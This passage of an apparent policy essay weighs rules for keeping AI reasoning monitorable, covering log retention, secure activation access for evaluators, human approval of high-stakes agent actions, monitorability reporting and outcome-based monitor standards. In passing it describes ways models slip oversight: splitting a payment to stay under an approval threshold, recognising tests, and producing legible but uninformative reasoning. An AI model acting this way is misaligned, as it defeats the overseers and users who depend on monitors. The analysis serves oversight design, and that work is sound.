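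| Keep chain-of-thought logs for a fixed time | Yes | Yes, after an incident | Privacy and legal exposure |
| Report falls in monitorability | Mostly | Yes | No agreed measure |
| Give vetted evaluators activation access on secure premises | Yes, at a few developers | Sometimes | Too few skilled evaluators, and too little time |
| Require human approval before high-stakes actions | Yes | Yes | Delay and human attention |

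Nobody can meet a general duty to explain a model's decisions causally. Even on short prompts, Anthropic's circuit tracing took hours and usually failed to produce a satisfying explanation. The hard case is a person who has lost something because of a decision and deserves a reason. American credit law sets a more modest requirement. As Konrad and colleagues describe, lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and in 2022 the consumer finance regulator said this applied to black-box algorithms too, though it later withdrew that guidance.

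A lender could find useful reasons for a refusal by changing one detail of the application at a time and rerunning the model. If raising the applicant's income from $30,000 to $35,000 reverses the refusal and paying off her credit card doesn't, the lender can tell her something true that she can act on, and she can check whether the lender had her income right. This method doesn't reveal how the model computed the refusal, and it works best when the application has a limited number of details to change.

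Publishing raw chains of thought is easy, but the risks make it hard to justify. The public might notice some faults, but rivals could copy the model's abilities, users' private details could leak, and developers would have a reason to train the text to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues chose not to recommend for or against publication.

Regulators can get some of the benefit privately. The European Commission's Code requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a fault appears in one run in ten, five samples have a 41% chance of including it (1 − 0.9⁵). If it appears in one run in a hundred, the chance is 5%, and the AI Office would need about 300 samples to raise it to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more than five samples, and should do so for serious risks.

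A requirement to keep logs meets the test better. The Code gives a strong reason for it, which is that information about a serious incident may be lost or overwritten before the developer knows the incident happened. Signatories must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but that duty doesn't set a period for keeping the ordinary logs needed to discover an incident.

Text is easy to store. At about four bytes per token, a million 5,000-token traces a day take up 20 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. For a model like Llama 3.3 70B, storing every activation for the same traces would take about 6.5 million gigabytes a day. A law could therefore require developers to keep the text and the model version, so that an investigator could recompute the activations for the few cases that matter.

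The right period depends on how long people take to notice harm. Suppose the delay follows an exponential curve with an average of m days, and the developer deletes its logs after T days. The share of harmful cases that people discover too late is then

e^(−T/m)

If the delay averages 60 days, a 30-day retention limit loses the evidence in 61% of cases and a 180-day limit in 5%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody seems to have published the real delays for AI incidents. Six months would be a defensible starting point for agents that can move money, change records or reach other companies' systems. A shorter period would suit casual conversations, which contain more private matters and usually have less serious consequences. A fixed period also prevents developers from choosing a short one so that less evidence survives.

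Activation access on secure premises is the hardest of the six to judge. The pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a developer can host outside evaluators, but tools for reading activations have a mixed record and often did no better than well-designed questions. The best reason to require access is evaluation awareness, because outputs are least trustworthy when a model recognises that it is being tested. It makes sense to start with the few models that are highly capable and able to recognise tests, and to give evaluators at least the 20 business days in the Code. A team assessing one model at a time could then cover about 12 a year, so wider coverage would require more teams.

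Evaluators must also be able to tell someone what they find. For models already on the market, the Code protects independent evaluators from retaliation if they follow its conditions, and it normally prevents the developer from blocking publication for more than 30 business days. These terms are much stronger than those of some of the 2026 pilots. They wouldn't help with an unreleased model, but evaluators could report to a regulator instead.

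Unlike the other five requirements, human approval doesn't depend on access to internal states. Reviewing all of an agent's 200 tool calls would take far too long, but if only four were irreversible, reviewing those at ten minutes each would take 40 minutes. Most people would accept that delay for an agent that can transfer their savings.

"High-stakes" is hard to define in a rule about which actions need approval. If the rule covers only payments over $1,000, an agent could send $10,000 in 100 payments of $100 without asking anyone, so the rule should also cover the total. Approvers also need enough information to know when to refuse. Showing them the agent's reasoning might help, but a plausible justification could persuade them to approve something they would otherwise have questioned. They should at least see the action, its likely effects and any alert from a monitor, and have time to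 read them, because someone who approves 500 requests a day is unlikely to stop a harmful one.

### Reporting a loss of monitorability

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called for developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model and use them in decisions about training and release. For example, they suggested that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, or explain publicly why it had chosen an architecture with less readable reasoning. It might also accept a small fall in monitorability if the training that caused it made the model behave much better.

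OpenAI already publishes some of these measurements, so the duty is feasible for at least one large developer. The EU Code also provides an official recipient for such reports, as Constantin observed during the argument over Astra. But the Code's example of a chain of thought that is "less legible" covers only part of the problem. When Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk while answering a history question, its text was legible but revealed nothing about the answer. The Code's wider requirement to report information relevant to judging whether safeguards work should cover that case too. The AI Office could remove the doubt by explicitly asking developers to report monitorability.

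A useful report would have to compare like with like. The developer should run the old and new models on the same tests with the same monitor and the same false-alarm rate, and use enough cases. Suppose the monitor catches misconduct in 90 of 100 runs of the old model and 80 of 100 runs of the new one. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.05

so the ten-point fall is two standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. With 400 runs of each model, the same fall would be four standard errors and very unlikely to be an accident. Without a minimum number of runs, a developer could dismiss almost any fall as noise.

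If a reported fall in the score automatically blocked a release, developers would have a strong reason to train for a high score on the published tests, and the score would soon be less informative. Regulators could instead respond with a closer examination, stronger monitoring of the model's actions or a narrower release. Evaluators should keep some of their tests private.

Reporting may not be enough if readable models are expensive. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treats this as a coordination problem. All developers might prefer that models remain monitorable, but each could fear losing customers to a rival that abandons readable reasoning to save money. A simple version of the argument shows that the right policy depends on the size of the monitorability tax, which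 is the added cost of keeping a model monitorable. Let t be the tax on a developer, b the benefit of monitoring to that developer, and B the benefit to society.

- If t is less than b, developers have their own reasons to keep models readable, and shared tests and published results may be enough.
- If t lies between b and B, society gains when developers pay the tax, but each one would rather not. This is where an agreement between companies, a national law or an international agreement could help.
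- If t is greater than B, the rule costs more than it is worth, and overseers should look for another way to monitor the model.

No published figure shows which of the three cases applies to the newest models. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend steps that would be useful in all of them. Developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results, governments should prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers should work on monitoring models that don't reason in readable text.

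A promise to limit hidden reasoning is worth little if nobody can check it. Outsiders currently have to trust Pachocki's statement about the depth of computation in OpenAI's models. The Code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of each model's architecture and give it to the AI Office on request. A few engineers with that description and some access to the model could probably check a claim like Pachocki's without publishing the design.

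### Fixing a method or an outcome

Legislators could require a particular method, such as a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor on every agent. An inspector can easily check whether the monitor is running, and developers know exactly what to do. But a method can lose its value quickly, as the sharp rise in CoT controllability between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra suggests. A law that took two years to pass could require a monitor that no longer worked well by the time the law took effect.

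A rule about training methods could also block improvements. Bakker and Anwar found a form of training that affects the chain of thought and makes models easier to monitor. A ban on all training that affects the chain of thought, which would have seemed sensible after OpenAI's earlier experiments, would have prohibited it. Korbak and colleagues had warned that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out better safety measures.

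An outcome rule would set a required result and let the developer choose the method. It might require a monitoring system to catch at least 90% of the sabotage attempts made by an independent team while flagging no more than 0.1% of harmless work. A developer could meet that requirement with a chain-of-thought monitor today and activation probes next year. The independent team is essential because a developer that wrote its own test could choose attempts its monitor was good at catching.

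Outcome rules are much less effective for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a model causes a serious failure in fewer than one task in a million, evaluators would need about three million tasks without a failure. Those tasks would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model couldn't detect that they were tests. Waiting for real failures isn't an acceptable alternative when one could kill dozens of people.

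For most duties, a mixture of law, technical standards and developer discretion is better. Legislators can write into law the procedures that will remain useful whatever the technology, such as keeping records, reporting major changes and giving qualified outsiders access. Technical standards that regulators revise at least once a year can set the required performance of monitors, and developers can still choose which monitors to use.

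The EU Code already works partly this way. It recognises that a developer may reach equal or better safety by other means, and it lets signatories replace some of its listed security measures with alternatives that achieve the same objectives. They must keep a record of their reasons for relying on a newer process, so that the AI Office can question the choice. This flexibility is valuable only if the AI Office has staff who can judge whether a method is actually better or just cheaper.

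The state laws leave even more of the method to developers, because each company writes the framework it must follow. A company can update its framework as tools improve, without waiting for the legislature. But a company could also promise very little, and an auditor who checks only whether it kept its promises could give a weak framework a clean report. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every framework to contain a few basic items, including an error rate for each monitor on which the developer's safety case depends and a date by which someone independent must retest that monitor.
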